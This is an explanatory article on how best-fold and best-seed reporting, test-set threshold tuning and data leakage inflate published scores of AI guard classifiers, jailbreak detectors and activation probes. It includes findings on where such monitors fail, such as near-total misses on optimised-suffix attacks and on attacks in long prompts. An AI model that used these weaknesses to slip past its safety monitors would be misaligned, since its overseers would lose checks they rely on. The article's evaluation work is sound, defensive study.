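# How fold selection, threshold tuning and data leakage inflate the reported performance of AI safety classifiers

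## How guard classifiers are scored, and where a score can be inflated

A guard classifier is a model that reads a large language model's input or output and labels it harmful or safe. Companies place them around chatbots and AI agents because training a language model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every attack. The system may block a flagged prompt or first send it to a slower, more expensive check. Published scores for guard classifiers are often nearly perfect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites earlier detectors that scored above 0.99 out of 1.

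A score like that partly reflects a real ability to tell attacks from ordinary prompts, but part of it can come from which of several training runs the researchers reported, where they set the cut-off between safe and harmful, and how they divided their data.

### Guards, jailbreak detectors and probes

Most guard classifiers are themselves language models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, where the guard classifies what the user wrote, from response classification, where it classifies what the model answered. The guard writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and researchers compute a score from its raw outputs for the two words. If z is the raw output for a word, the score is e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)), a number between 0 and 1. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard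 Technical Report*, 2025) adds a middle label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe.

A jailbreak detector is a guard classifier that detects prompts written to get past a model's safety training. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a long series of tests of one such detector, MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics). MTK compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts at successive layers of the language model, and flags the prompt if its pattern of nearest neighbours looks unlike that of harmless text.

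A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes add little computation because the model produces these activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest, a linear probe, multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by learned weights, averages the results over the prompt, and flags the prompt if the average is high enough. The categories overlap, since MTK also uses activations and a probe can serve as a guard.

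### From raw prompts to a published number

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a good example because it documents every step for DeBERTa-v3-FT, a prompt injection detector. Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking and uses text written by an attacker to try to override the developer's instructions to the model.

Shire and Kim took attacks from three public datasets, the largest of which supplied 8,423 examples. For two rare attack types, they had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase real attacks. Harmless prompts came mostly from four public collections of instructions and conversations, and were also paraphrased. They divided the resulting 35,000 labelled prompts into 27,093 for training, which sets the model's weights, 3,989 for validation, which guides every choice between versions of the model, and 3,918 for testing. The test prompts should be used only for the final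 measurement. They used a grouped split, which keeps all paraphrases and disguised copies of one source prompt in the same set.

They then trained DeBERTa-v3, a general-purpose text model from Microsoft, for three passes over the training data and kept the saved version with the best validation score. They did this five times, each with a different seed, which is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce noticeably different detectors.

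Each trained model gives a prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags prompts that score above a chosen threshold. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, kept the one with the best validation result, and fixed it before evaluating on the test set. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five seeds, but the test results barely differed because performance was nearly flat over that range. The published F1 of 0.988 is the average over the seeds.

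Other teams set the threshold differently. Tehabsim and colleagues first choose the false alarm rate they will accept. With a 5% limit and 200 harmless calibration prompts, the threshold goes where about ten of the prompts score above it. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data, in which a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as heavily as a rate of missed attacks.

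Some researchers use cross-validation instead of a single fixed test set. Fomin split a collection of prompts into five equal parts, or folds, trained a probe on four of them and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every fold had been used for testing.

### What the metrics measure

Every metric that depends on a threshold comes from four counts, usually laid out as a confusion matrix. The test set in *PIDS-Bench* holds 2,070 attacks and 1,848 harmless prompts, and the averages that Shire and Kim report imply a matrix very close to this one:

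| | Attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,044 true positives (TP) | 23 false positives (FP) |
| Passed | 26 false negatives (FN) | 1,825 true negatives (TN) |

The standard metrics follow:

- True-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate: TP / (TP + FN) = 2,044 / 2,070 = 0.987
- False-positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN) = 23 / 1,848 = 0.012
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 2,044 / 2,067 = 0.989
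- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4,088 / 4,137 = 0.988

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt in which the attack scores higher, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives about 0.5. DeBERTa-v3-FT reaches 0.998, and Fomin's cross-validated probe reaches 0.996, but the probe's AUROC drops when whole datasets are held out.

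A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss almost every attack at a strict threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-3 against a type of attack that appends a machine-optimised suffix to a harmful request. The AUROC was 0.918, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, MTK caught only 0.2% of the attacks. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but nearly all of them scored below the top 5% of harmless prompts, which determine the threshold.

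### Flagging everything

A detector can get a high F1 without distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts. One that flags every prompt misses no attack, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals p, the share of attacks in the test set. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.667 when half the test prompts are attacks and 0.795 when 66% are.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything. Suppose it flags *c* prompts at random from a set containing *a* attacks, where *p* is the fraction of prompts that are attacks. On average *cp* of the flags are correct, so its expected F1 is 2*cp* / (*a* + *c*), which increases with *c* until every prompt is flagged. They also showed that for a detector whose scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold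 for F1 is half the best achievable F1, and so never above 0.5. Tuning a weak detector for F1 therefore pushes it towards over-flagging.

The counts that Liu and colleagues give for seven common prompt benchmarks make it possible to work out what flagging everything would earn on each:

| Benchmark | Harmful | Safe | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 362 | 2,491 | 0.225 |
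| OpenAI Moderation | 522 | 1,158 | 0.474 |
| WildGuardMix | 754 | 971 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | 0.615 |
| Aegis | 233 | 126 | 0.787 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0 | 1.000 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 0 | 1.000 |

This average of 0.673 requires no ability to detect harm. Papers commonly report averages over such benchmarks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives F1 averages of 90.9 and 92.1 out of 100 for two sizes of an input guard on seven prompt benchmarks, including SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where over-flagging does not lower the score. Those averages are far above the baseline, so the guards clearly detect something. The same paper lists a competitor, Nemotron-3.5-Safety, at 63.2 on responses from the SafeRLHF benchmark. Half of the SafeRLHF sample that Liu and colleagues used is harmful. If the balance is the same in both papers, a rule that flags every response would score 66.7, higher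 than Nemotron. Nemotron may still be more useful than that rule, since F1 alone cannot distinguish a cautious guard from one with no ability to detect harm.

Some commercial products score close to the baseline. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Lakera Guard detects 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flags 81.9% of harmless requests phrased to look like jailbreaks. On an even mix of the two, those rates give an F1 of about 0.69.

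The problem shrinks when harmful examples are rare in the test set. They make up 3.7% of the data in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.07. A high F1 on that data requires telling harmful examples from harmless ones.

### Base rates

Attacks make up about half of many test sets and a tiny fraction of real traffic. TPR and FPR do not depend on that fraction, but precision does. If π is the share of attacks in the traffic,

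precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a detector has a TPR of 90%. In a million prompts, it catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks. At an FPR of 5% it also flags 49,950 harmless prompts, so precision is about 2%. Cutting the FPR to 1% still leaves 9,990 false alarms and raises precision to only about 8%. At that 1% FPR, the detector's F1 is 0.15, but it would be above 0.9 on a balanced test set.

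Shire and Kim calculate that DeBERTa-v3-FT's precision also falls, to 0.43 with 99 harmless prompts for every attack and to 0.07 with 999. This doesn't mean anyone did anything wrong, because a balanced test set measures performance at a different ratio of attacks to harmless prompts from the one an operator sees. A TPR at a stated low FPR carries over to real traffic much better than an F1 does.

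### Where the three practices enter

Leakage, the earliest source of inflation, starts when researchers divide the data. Information about the test set reaches training or model selection, most often because the same attack templates or source datasets supply examples to both the training and test sets. The grouped split in *PIDS-Bench* keeps variants of one prompt together, but a single language model wrote the template-based attacks in both sets, so they still share a style. DeBERTa-v3-FT scores 0.997 on the template-derived part of the test set and 0.983 on the rest. Shire and Kim rightly treat the lower figure as their main result.

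Researchers can inflate a score after training by comparing several trained versions, each from a different fold or seed, and reporting only the one that did best on the test data. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by training each probe with 100 seeds, choosing the seed with the lowest validation error, and reporting that seed's test error. For cross-validation, the equivalent safeguard is nested cross-validation, in which researchers make all such choices within the training part of each split.

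The last point at which a score can be inflated is the choice of threshold. Researchers compute the score at every possible threshold on the test set and report the highest, although nobody running the detector would have the labels needed to find that threshold. This practice cannot affect AUROC, but fold selection and data leakage can.

### Inflation and distribution shift

Inflation is the reported score minus the score the same detector would get on fresh data of the same kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it later classifies. Both leave users with worse performance than the paper reported, and they are easy to confuse.

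The averages for Chinese and multilingual text in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* show how a score can be inflated. They use the better of strict and loose mode for each benchmark, a choice the report discloses, but an operator has to pick one mode. Unless one mode wins on every benchmark, the reported average is higher than the average for either mode, so the operator should expect a lower score even on new prompts from the same sources.

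Distribution shift can raise a classifier's false alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for MTK on Llama-2 to give 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and the rate stayed close to 5% on held-out Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, the same threshold produced false alarms 23.6% of the time, and the rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. Shift can also make a classifier miss more attacks. A linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts.

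Measuring again properly removes inflation without changing the detector's actual performance. Distribution shift requires new training data, a new threshold or a different design.

Some scores are hard to classify as inflated or fair. Kramár and colleagues found that the seed with the best test score often did much better on the test data than the seed chosen on validation data. Some of that gap is presumably luck and would vanish on a fresh test set. But their test prompts deliberately differ from their validation prompts, so some seeds may handle unfamiliar input better. Leakage is even harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as "the same kind" of data. A test set built from known templates gives a fair estimate for a detector that only has to recognise new prompts built from those templates, but it inflates the score if the paper claims to detect jailbreaks in general.

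## Statistical theory of reporting the best fold or seed

A detector's test score depends partly on luck, because another sample of the same kind of prompts would have been slightly easier or harder. A score that a researcher chose in advance to report is about as likely to be lucky as unlucky, but the highest of five scores is probably a lucky one.

This happens even when all five detectors are equally good. Suppose each has the same true accuracy μ, and detector i scores μ + Z_i, where the noise Z_i averages zero. The highest score is μ plus the largest Z_i. The largest of several numbers is never below their average, so the highest score overestimates μ on average unless the scores always agree. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give the probability of an overestimate. If each of k independent scores is equally likely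 to fall above or below μ, the highest score exceeds μ with probability 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 97% for five scores.

### How large the inflation is

If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the best of k independent scores is on average m_k × σ too high, where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) lists m_k as 1.16 for five scores, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, so going from five scores to fifty less than doubles the inflation.

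For an accuracy p measured on n test items, σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true accuracy of 90%, that is 3 percentage points with 100 items and 0.95 points with 1,000. The best score would then read, on average:

| Test items per score | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.5% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 91.1% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.7% |

These figures are somewhat too high for small test sets and accuracies near 100%, because a score cannot go above 100%. Viakhirev and colleagues studied three groups of small classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, and tested each of eight candidates on its own eight items. The normal model predicted that the winner's score would be 7.6 to 7.9 points too high, but it was only 2.1 to 2.4 points too high.

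Best-fold reporting therefore matters when each fold has a few hundred items but hardly matters with several thousand. At 90% accuracy, each of five folds needs about 4,900 items to keep the inflation below half a percentage point. Large datasets can keep the inflation small. In *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), the best F1 of the five folds is less than 0.1 point above the mean.

A small inflation in accuracy can matter for a detector with a near-perfect score. If the true accuracy is 99% and each of five folds has 1,000 items, the best fold has an error rate of about 0.65% on average instead of 1%. Reporting that fold raises accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point, but it lowers the reported error rate by about a third.

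The relevant n is the number of items used to compute the metric. One attack type in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests of the MTK detector has only 19 prompts. They measured a 74% detection rate on it for Llama-2, which gives a σ of about 10 points, so the best of five samples of that size would be roughly 12 points too high.

Near-copies also reduce the effective size of a test set. Suppose 1,000 attacks consist of 50 templates with 20 variants each, and the detector's errors on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times what it would be for 1,000 unrelated prompts, so the score is as noisy as one from about 95 unrelated prompts. At 90% accuracy, the best score from five such folds would again be about 3.5 points too high. Jailbreak datasets often have this structure. In MTK's released data, 500 prompts of one attack type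 share a single harmful request and differ mainly in the suffix after it.

A grouped split prevents leakage between such variants, but it also makes the folds more uneven, because one fold may happen to get the easy templates. Reporting only the best fold is therefore more misleading after a grouped split than after a random one.

### Folds are not independent draws

The calculation assumes independent scores, but in five-fold cross-validation any two detectors share three of their four training folds. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) explains that this overlap makes the errors on different folds dependent. It also cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validated score is unbiased for every kind of data.

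Positive correlation between scores reduces the inflation. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, some of the noise shifts all of them together, and only the rest can put one ahead of the others. The best score then exceeds the true value by m_k × σ × √(1 − ρ) on average. At ρ = 0.5, the multiplier on σ for five scores falls from 1.16 to 0.82.

The correction is probably modest for folds, because each fold still has its own test prompts, and with 100 prompts the random choice of those prompts is likely to cause most of the noise. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) shows that overlap between training sets does not increase the leading term in the variance of ordinary cross-validation. The calculation that assumes independence is a reasonable but inexact guide to the best of five folds.

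Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits does not solve the problem. As *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* points out, the spread over repeats measures how much the result depends on the split, not how much it would change with a new dataset. Ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation also produce fifty fold scores to pick from.

### Seeds, checkpoints, layers and architectures

Researchers usually score different seeds on the same test prompts, so much of the noise is shared. An easy test set, for example, raises every seed's score. The inflation from picking the best seed therefore depends on how often one seed gets a prompt right that another gets wrong. If the seeds are equally accurate and each pair differs in this way on a share d of the n test prompts, the best of k seeds scores about m_k × √(d / 2n) too high, where m_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard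 normal draws. With 1,000 prompts and d = 4%, the best of five seeds is about 0.5 points too high and the best of fifty about 1 point. Using a separate test set for each seed would roughly double both figures at 90% accuracy.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect of sharing test items. They compared eight ways of prompting and sampling from one language model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, with a budget of 64 questions. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the highest score was on average 3.09 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each answered its own eight questions, the excess was 18.87 points, because each score was much noisier and the configurations no longer faced the same easy or hard questions. The highest-scoring configuration was not always the most accurate one, so its score exceeded its own true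 accuracy by slightly more, 3.5 points with shared questions and 21.4 with separate ones.

Seeds can also differ in true accuracy, and then the best seed's lead is only partly luck. If true accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation τ, and the noise they do not share has standard deviation σ, then on average a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the mean will remain on new data. When τ equals σ, that fraction is half. Viakhirev and colleagues also tested sixteen seeds of one small image classifier and found that true accuracy differed by up to 2.4 points, yet most of the best seed's apparent gain was luck.

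How much reporting the best seed inflates a result depends heavily on the metric. *TRACE* (2026) reports results over three seeds for a detector of harmful language model output. For responses from Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of F1 across seeds was between 0.4 and 1.1 points on two benchmarks, while AUROC varied by about 0.1 point. The expected maximum of three normal draws is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting the best seed would raise F1 by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points and barely change AUROC. The false-positive rate was far less stable, averaging 6.1% on one benchmark with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the best of three seeds would show about 3.7%. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a single-seed false-positive rate is less reliable than a single-seed AUROC. The main results in *TRACE* come from one seed, whose F1 is close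 to the average.

The seeds configured in the MTK release rank first out of 50 on three language models and second on the fourth. A high rank does not prove that anyone picked a seed for its score, and Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why these seeds rank so high.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and choosing one by its test score has the same effect as choosing a seed that way. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured this effect for 12 detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules with an odd structure. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC instead of the last one raised the average AUROC over nine datasets by 5.12 points.

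Some of that gain could be real, since the last checkpoint is not always the best. To check, Lu and Yan took eight of the datasets, chose checkpoints on one half of the test graphs and scored them on the other half. The chosen checkpoints still beat the last ones by 2.86 points. Choosing and scoring on the same half added another 3.64 points, so slightly more than half of the total gain was inflation. They also shuffled the test labels so that no checkpoint could really be better than another, and picking the highest-scoring checkpoint still gained 3.80 points over the last one. The models they tested are not safety detectors, and their AUROCs are mostly between 0.60 and 0.80, which leaves more room for luck than an AUROC of 0.99 does.

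Researchers who train probes can also choose among layers, since a probe can use a language model's activations from any of dozens of them. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so their scores are correlated, and reporting the best layer inflates the result less than it would if the scores were independent. Researchers can easily avoid this inflation by choosing the layer without using the test data. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for their own linear probe, choosing the layer by cross-validation on the training prompts and not using the test attacks.

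Architectures tend to differ more than seeds or neighbouring layers do, both in true accuracy and in which prompts they get wrong. Combining five seeds, 30 layers and four architectures gives 600 candidates, for which m_k is about 3.1. Correlation will reduce the effect, but a reader who sees only the winner cannot tell how many candidates it beat. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, notes, however, that the bias can be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

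### Tuning on data with nothing to find

To demonstrate selection bias, Varma and Simon simulated datasets like those in cancer genetics, with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random measurements per sample. Nothing distinguished the classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

They tuned two kinds of classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, then treated that error as the result. It averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for a support vector machine. For both methods, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets. Each cross-validation had kept its training and test samples apart, so the bias came entirely from reporting the minimum error.

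*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that heavy tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 small datasets and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the tuning had begun to fit chance patterns in the sample. On a real heart disease dataset, a flexible classifier with a separate setting for each input had a better selection score than a simple one, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one.

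Cawley and Talbot then measured the inflation on 13 standard datasets. In one procedure, they tuned two settings on all the data and kept them fixed during cross-validation. In the other, they retuned them on each fold's training data. The first procedure gave a lower error on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points. The largest gap was on a breast cancer dataset, where three learning algorithms, each tuned properly, had differed by only 0.22 points.

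This kind of bias can change which method appears best. Many papers had used another shortcut, tuning the settings on the first five of 100 data splits and applying the median values to all of them. When Cawley and Talbot used it for one classifier and tuned two others properly, the first appeared significantly better, although the three had been indistinguishable under equal treatment. Using the shortcut for every method is also unfair, because the benefit was largest for methods whose tuning was least reliable. On the heart disease data, it reduced one classifier's reported error by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. A table that compares a heavily tuned new detector with lightly tuned baselines has the same problem.

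### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes this bias by treating the selection as part of training. Varma and Simon argued for it, but the idea is older. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

Suppose a team has 5,000 labelled prompts and wants to choose one of 30 layers for a probe. The procedure is:

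1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds of 1,000, with variants of the same prompt in the same fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 4,000 prompts into five inner folds of 800.
3. For each layer, train a probe on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Do this for each inner fold in turn and average the scores.
4. Choose the layer with the best average, set the threshold using the same inner results, and retrain the probe on all 4,000 prompts.
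5. Score this probe once on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and report the average of the five outer scores.

No outer fold influences the probe it tests. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the inner loop should cover every choice that depends on the data, including preprocessing, thresholds and the type of model. Reporting only the best of the five outer scores would inflate the reported performance again.

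The result estimates the performance of the whole procedure of choosing and training a probe, which may select different layers in the five outer folds. To get a detector to deploy, the team runs the inner procedure once on all 5,000 prompts. If the selected layer varies widely across the outer folds, then probably either the choice makes little difference or there are too few data to settle it.

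The drawback is the number of training runs. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) calculates the runs in the inner search by multiplying the numbers of outer folds, inner folds and candidates. Here that is 5 × 5 × 30 = 750, plus five retrainings. This takes little compute for linear probes but is often impractical for guard classifiers that are themselves language models. A team with plenty of data can get the same protection from a separate test set that it uses only once.

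In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation slightly overestimated the error. It gave 54.2% for shrunken centroids on random data, where the true error was 50%, and 35.3% for the support vector machine on data with a real difference between the classes, where the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but extra samples cannot help on random data. There, the overestimate probably arises because removing a sample leaves 19 examples of its class and 20 of the other, which biases the classifier slightly towards the wrong class.

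Nested cross-validation does not always lower a score. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used it to check probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Compared with ordinary cross-validation, the nested version gave an AUROC 0.005 lower for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 higher for GPT-2-Large. This is only weak evidence that selection is harmless, because the ordinary score came from a fixed setting of eight dimensions rather than the best-scoring one.

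According to *Model validation in machine learning*, nested cross-validation also does not fix problems such as wrong labels, unrepresentative samples and outer folds that separate related examples. If variants of one jailbreak template fall in different outer folds, the nested score will still be too high.

### The EasyClassifier benchmark

In *EASYCLASSIFIER*, a paper on their program for training classifiers without writing code, Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) tested how well nested cross-validation predicts performance on data kept out of the analysis. They split each of ten public datasets in half at random with three different seeds, making 30 runs. The datasets had 149 to 2,523 rows and came from fields such as medicine, chemistry and political science. In each run, they compared seven types of classifier on the first half and measured the winner's performance on the second.

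The benchmark compares three scores that a researcher might report. The naive estimate is the winner's cross-validation score after preprocessing steps, such as scaling and filling in missing values, have used all the rows, including the test folds. The winner's own score comes from the same kind of comparison without that leak. The nested score repeats the whole comparison inside each outer fold. All figures are for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class:

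| Reported score | Average optimism, ten datasets | Optimism on the 183-row dataset | Score on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | 2.9 points | 9.9 points | 52.9% |
| Winner's own score | 2.5 points | 8.8 points | 55.6% |
| Nested score | 0.7 points | 2.5 points | 48.8% |

Most of the optimism came from reporting the winner's own score. The optimism was largest on the 183-row dataset on low birth weight. Half of that dataset is about 90 rows, so the standard error of an accuracy is around 5 points and a large selection effect is expected.

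The random-label test used an extra dataset of 300 rows on which no classifier can do better than 50%. The best of the seven classifiers appeared to reach 55.6%, while the nested score stayed near chance. The naive estimate was lower than the best classifier's score here, even though it also had the preprocessing leak, so that leak had no consistent effect.

The nested score was nearly right on average, but individual scores still differed from the measured performance by an average of 2.3 points in either direction, compared with 3.0 for the naive estimate. Nesting removes the systematic optimism but not the uncertainty that comes from having little data.

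None of these datasets contain safety data. Guard classifiers usually have far more examples, which should make the selection effect smaller, but their developers may also compare many more than seven candidates. The small difference between 2.9 and 2.5 points also doesn't show how much leakage matters in jailbreak datasets. Scaling a column with the test rows included reveals very little about any one test row, whereas near-copies of test prompts in the training set can reveal the correct labels.

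## Statistical theory of choosing the threshold on the test data

Choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test set is another way of reporting the best of many noisy results, even though the threshold is a single number. If the classifier gives n test prompts n different scores, a threshold can divide them into flagged and passed in n + 1 ways, each with its own F1.

The inflation is much smaller than it would be for n + 1 independent scores, because neighbouring thresholds classify all but one prompt the same way. It depends mainly on the size of the test set and how many thresholds the researchers tune.

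### A worked example with ten prompts

Suppose a detector scores five attacks (A) and five harmless prompts (H), and then a second set of ten from the same source. Each F1 below is the result of flagging every prompt down to that row:

| First draw | F1 | Second draw | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 A | 0.33 | 0.92 A | 0.33 |
| 0.90 A | 0.57 | 0.85 A | 0.57 |
| 0.80 A | 0.75 | 0.75 H | 0.50 |
| 0.70 H | 0.67 | 0.60 A | 0.67 |
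| 0.65 A | 0.80 | 0.55 A | 0.80 |
| 0.50 H | 0.73 | 0.45 H | 0.73 |
| 0.40 A | **0.83** | 0.42 H | **0.67** |
| 0.30 H | 0.77 | 0.35 A | 0.77 |
| 0.20 H | 0.71 | 0.25 H | 0.71 |
| 0.10 H | 0.67 | 0.15 H | 0.67 |

F1 rises whenever the threshold drops past an attack's score and falls whenever it drops past a harmless prompt's score, so the best threshold equals the score of one of the attacks. In the first draw that score is 0.40. At that threshold, the detector catches all five attacks with two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.83.

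In the second draw, the lowest attack scores 0.35 and two harmless prompts score just above 0.40. The same threshold now misses one attack and flags three harmless prompts, so F1 falls to 0.67, the same as flagging every prompt. A researcher who tuned the threshold on the second draw would have chosen 0.55 and reported an F1 of 0.80.

These scores are invented, and another pair of draws could show a smaller drop or none. For a detector with no ability at all, the average effect has an exact formula. If the scores are unrelated to the labels and the test set has m attacks and m harmless prompts, the highest accuracy over all thresholds averages

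1/2 + (4^m / C(2m, m) − 1) / 4m

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from 2m. This gives 65.3% for ten prompts, 55.8% for 100 and 51.9% for 1,000, although the detector's true accuracy is 50% at every threshold.

### How fast the inflation shrinks

A working detector's true accuracy peaks at one threshold and falls on either side. Near that peak, moving the threshold a distance d away lowers true accuracy by an amount roughly proportional to d². On a test set of n prompts, the two thresholds give different results only for the prompts that score between them. There are about n × d of those, so the noise in the measured accuracy difference is proportional to √(d/n). This noise can outweigh the loss in true accuracy only up to a distance of about n^(−1/3), so choosing the threshold on the test data inflates the reported accuracy by an amount proportional to n^(−2/3).

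A test set ten times as large therefore cuts the inflation by a factor of about 4.6. Inflation from picking the best seed falls with the square root of n, so the factor there is 3.2.

Choosing the threshold on the test data is less reliable for F1 than for accuracy when attacks are rare. Lipton and colleagues analysed a detector whose scores are unrelated to whether a prompt is an attack, for which the best policy is to flag everything. If a share b of the prompts are attacks, the highest-scoring prompt is an attack with probability b. When it is an attack and the test set is small, flagging that prompt alone gives a higher F1 than flagging everything, so tuning selects the wrong threshold. The chance of this mistake does not shrink until the test set reaches roughly 1/b² prompts, which is 10,000 when 1% are attacks.

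### Measurements from diagnostic medicine

Medical researchers have studied this bias for decades, because they often choose the cut-off for a blood test or questionnaire on the same patients they use to measure its accuracy. They report sensitivity, which is the TPR, and specificity, which is 1 minus the FPR. They usually choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, sensitivity + specificity − 1.

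Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, simulated studies with different sample sizes, score distributions and shares of sick patients. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies with 40 patients reported about 90% for each, and studies with 200 reported 86%. The inflation fell from about six points to two, a factor of about 3, close to the 2.9 predicted by the n^(−2/3) rule. The shape of the score distribution made little difference.

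Leeflang and colleagues also tried three more robust methods of choosing the cut-off: assuming a particular distribution for the scores, leaving out one patient at a time, and smoothing the ROC curve. These methods were less biased, but they did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

Real patients gave similar results. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies, about 10% of whom had major depression. In the whole pool, the best cut-off was a score of 8 or higher. They drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes, chose the best cut-off in each sample, and compared the apparent accuracy with that of a cut-off of 8 in the pool. The last column below applies the n^(−2/3) rule to the Youden figure for 100 people:

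| People per sample | Sensitivity overstated by | Specificity overstated by | Youden index overstated by | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 0.6 | 7.0 | |
| 200 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Nearly all the bias was in sensitivity. A sample of 100 has only about ten depressed people, so moving the cut-off slightly can greatly increase the share detected while barely lowering specificity. In a guard benchmark with few attacks, the detection rate is likewise the figure most likely to be inflated.

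The cut-offs were also unstable, ranging from 2 to 21 in samples of 100, and 8 was the optimum in only 17% of those samples. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants, in which 76% of the studies found an optimum different from the standard cut-off. They got the same variety by sampling repeatedly from one population, though researchers often conclude from such differences that their patients need a special cut-off.

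If the simulations of Leeflang and colleagues extrapolate to a test set of 2,000, choosing the threshold on that set would inflate sensitivity and specificity by about 0.4 percentage points each. The inflation is probably smaller for a near-perfect detector, since few prompts score close to its threshold. Tuning the threshold on thousands of test prompts therefore cannot explain much of a very high score. The inflation is much larger on small test sets, such as the 50 items on which *GuardNet* (2026) reports the maximum F1 over a threshold sweep.

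### Four ways to choose a threshold

From least to most harmful, the common practices are:

| Where the threshold comes from | Inflation of the test score | Could an operator use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | None | Yes |
| Tuned on validation data | None | Yes |
| Tuned once on the pooled test data | Small if the test set is large | Yes, but expect a lower score |
| Tuned separately on each test dataset | Largest | No |

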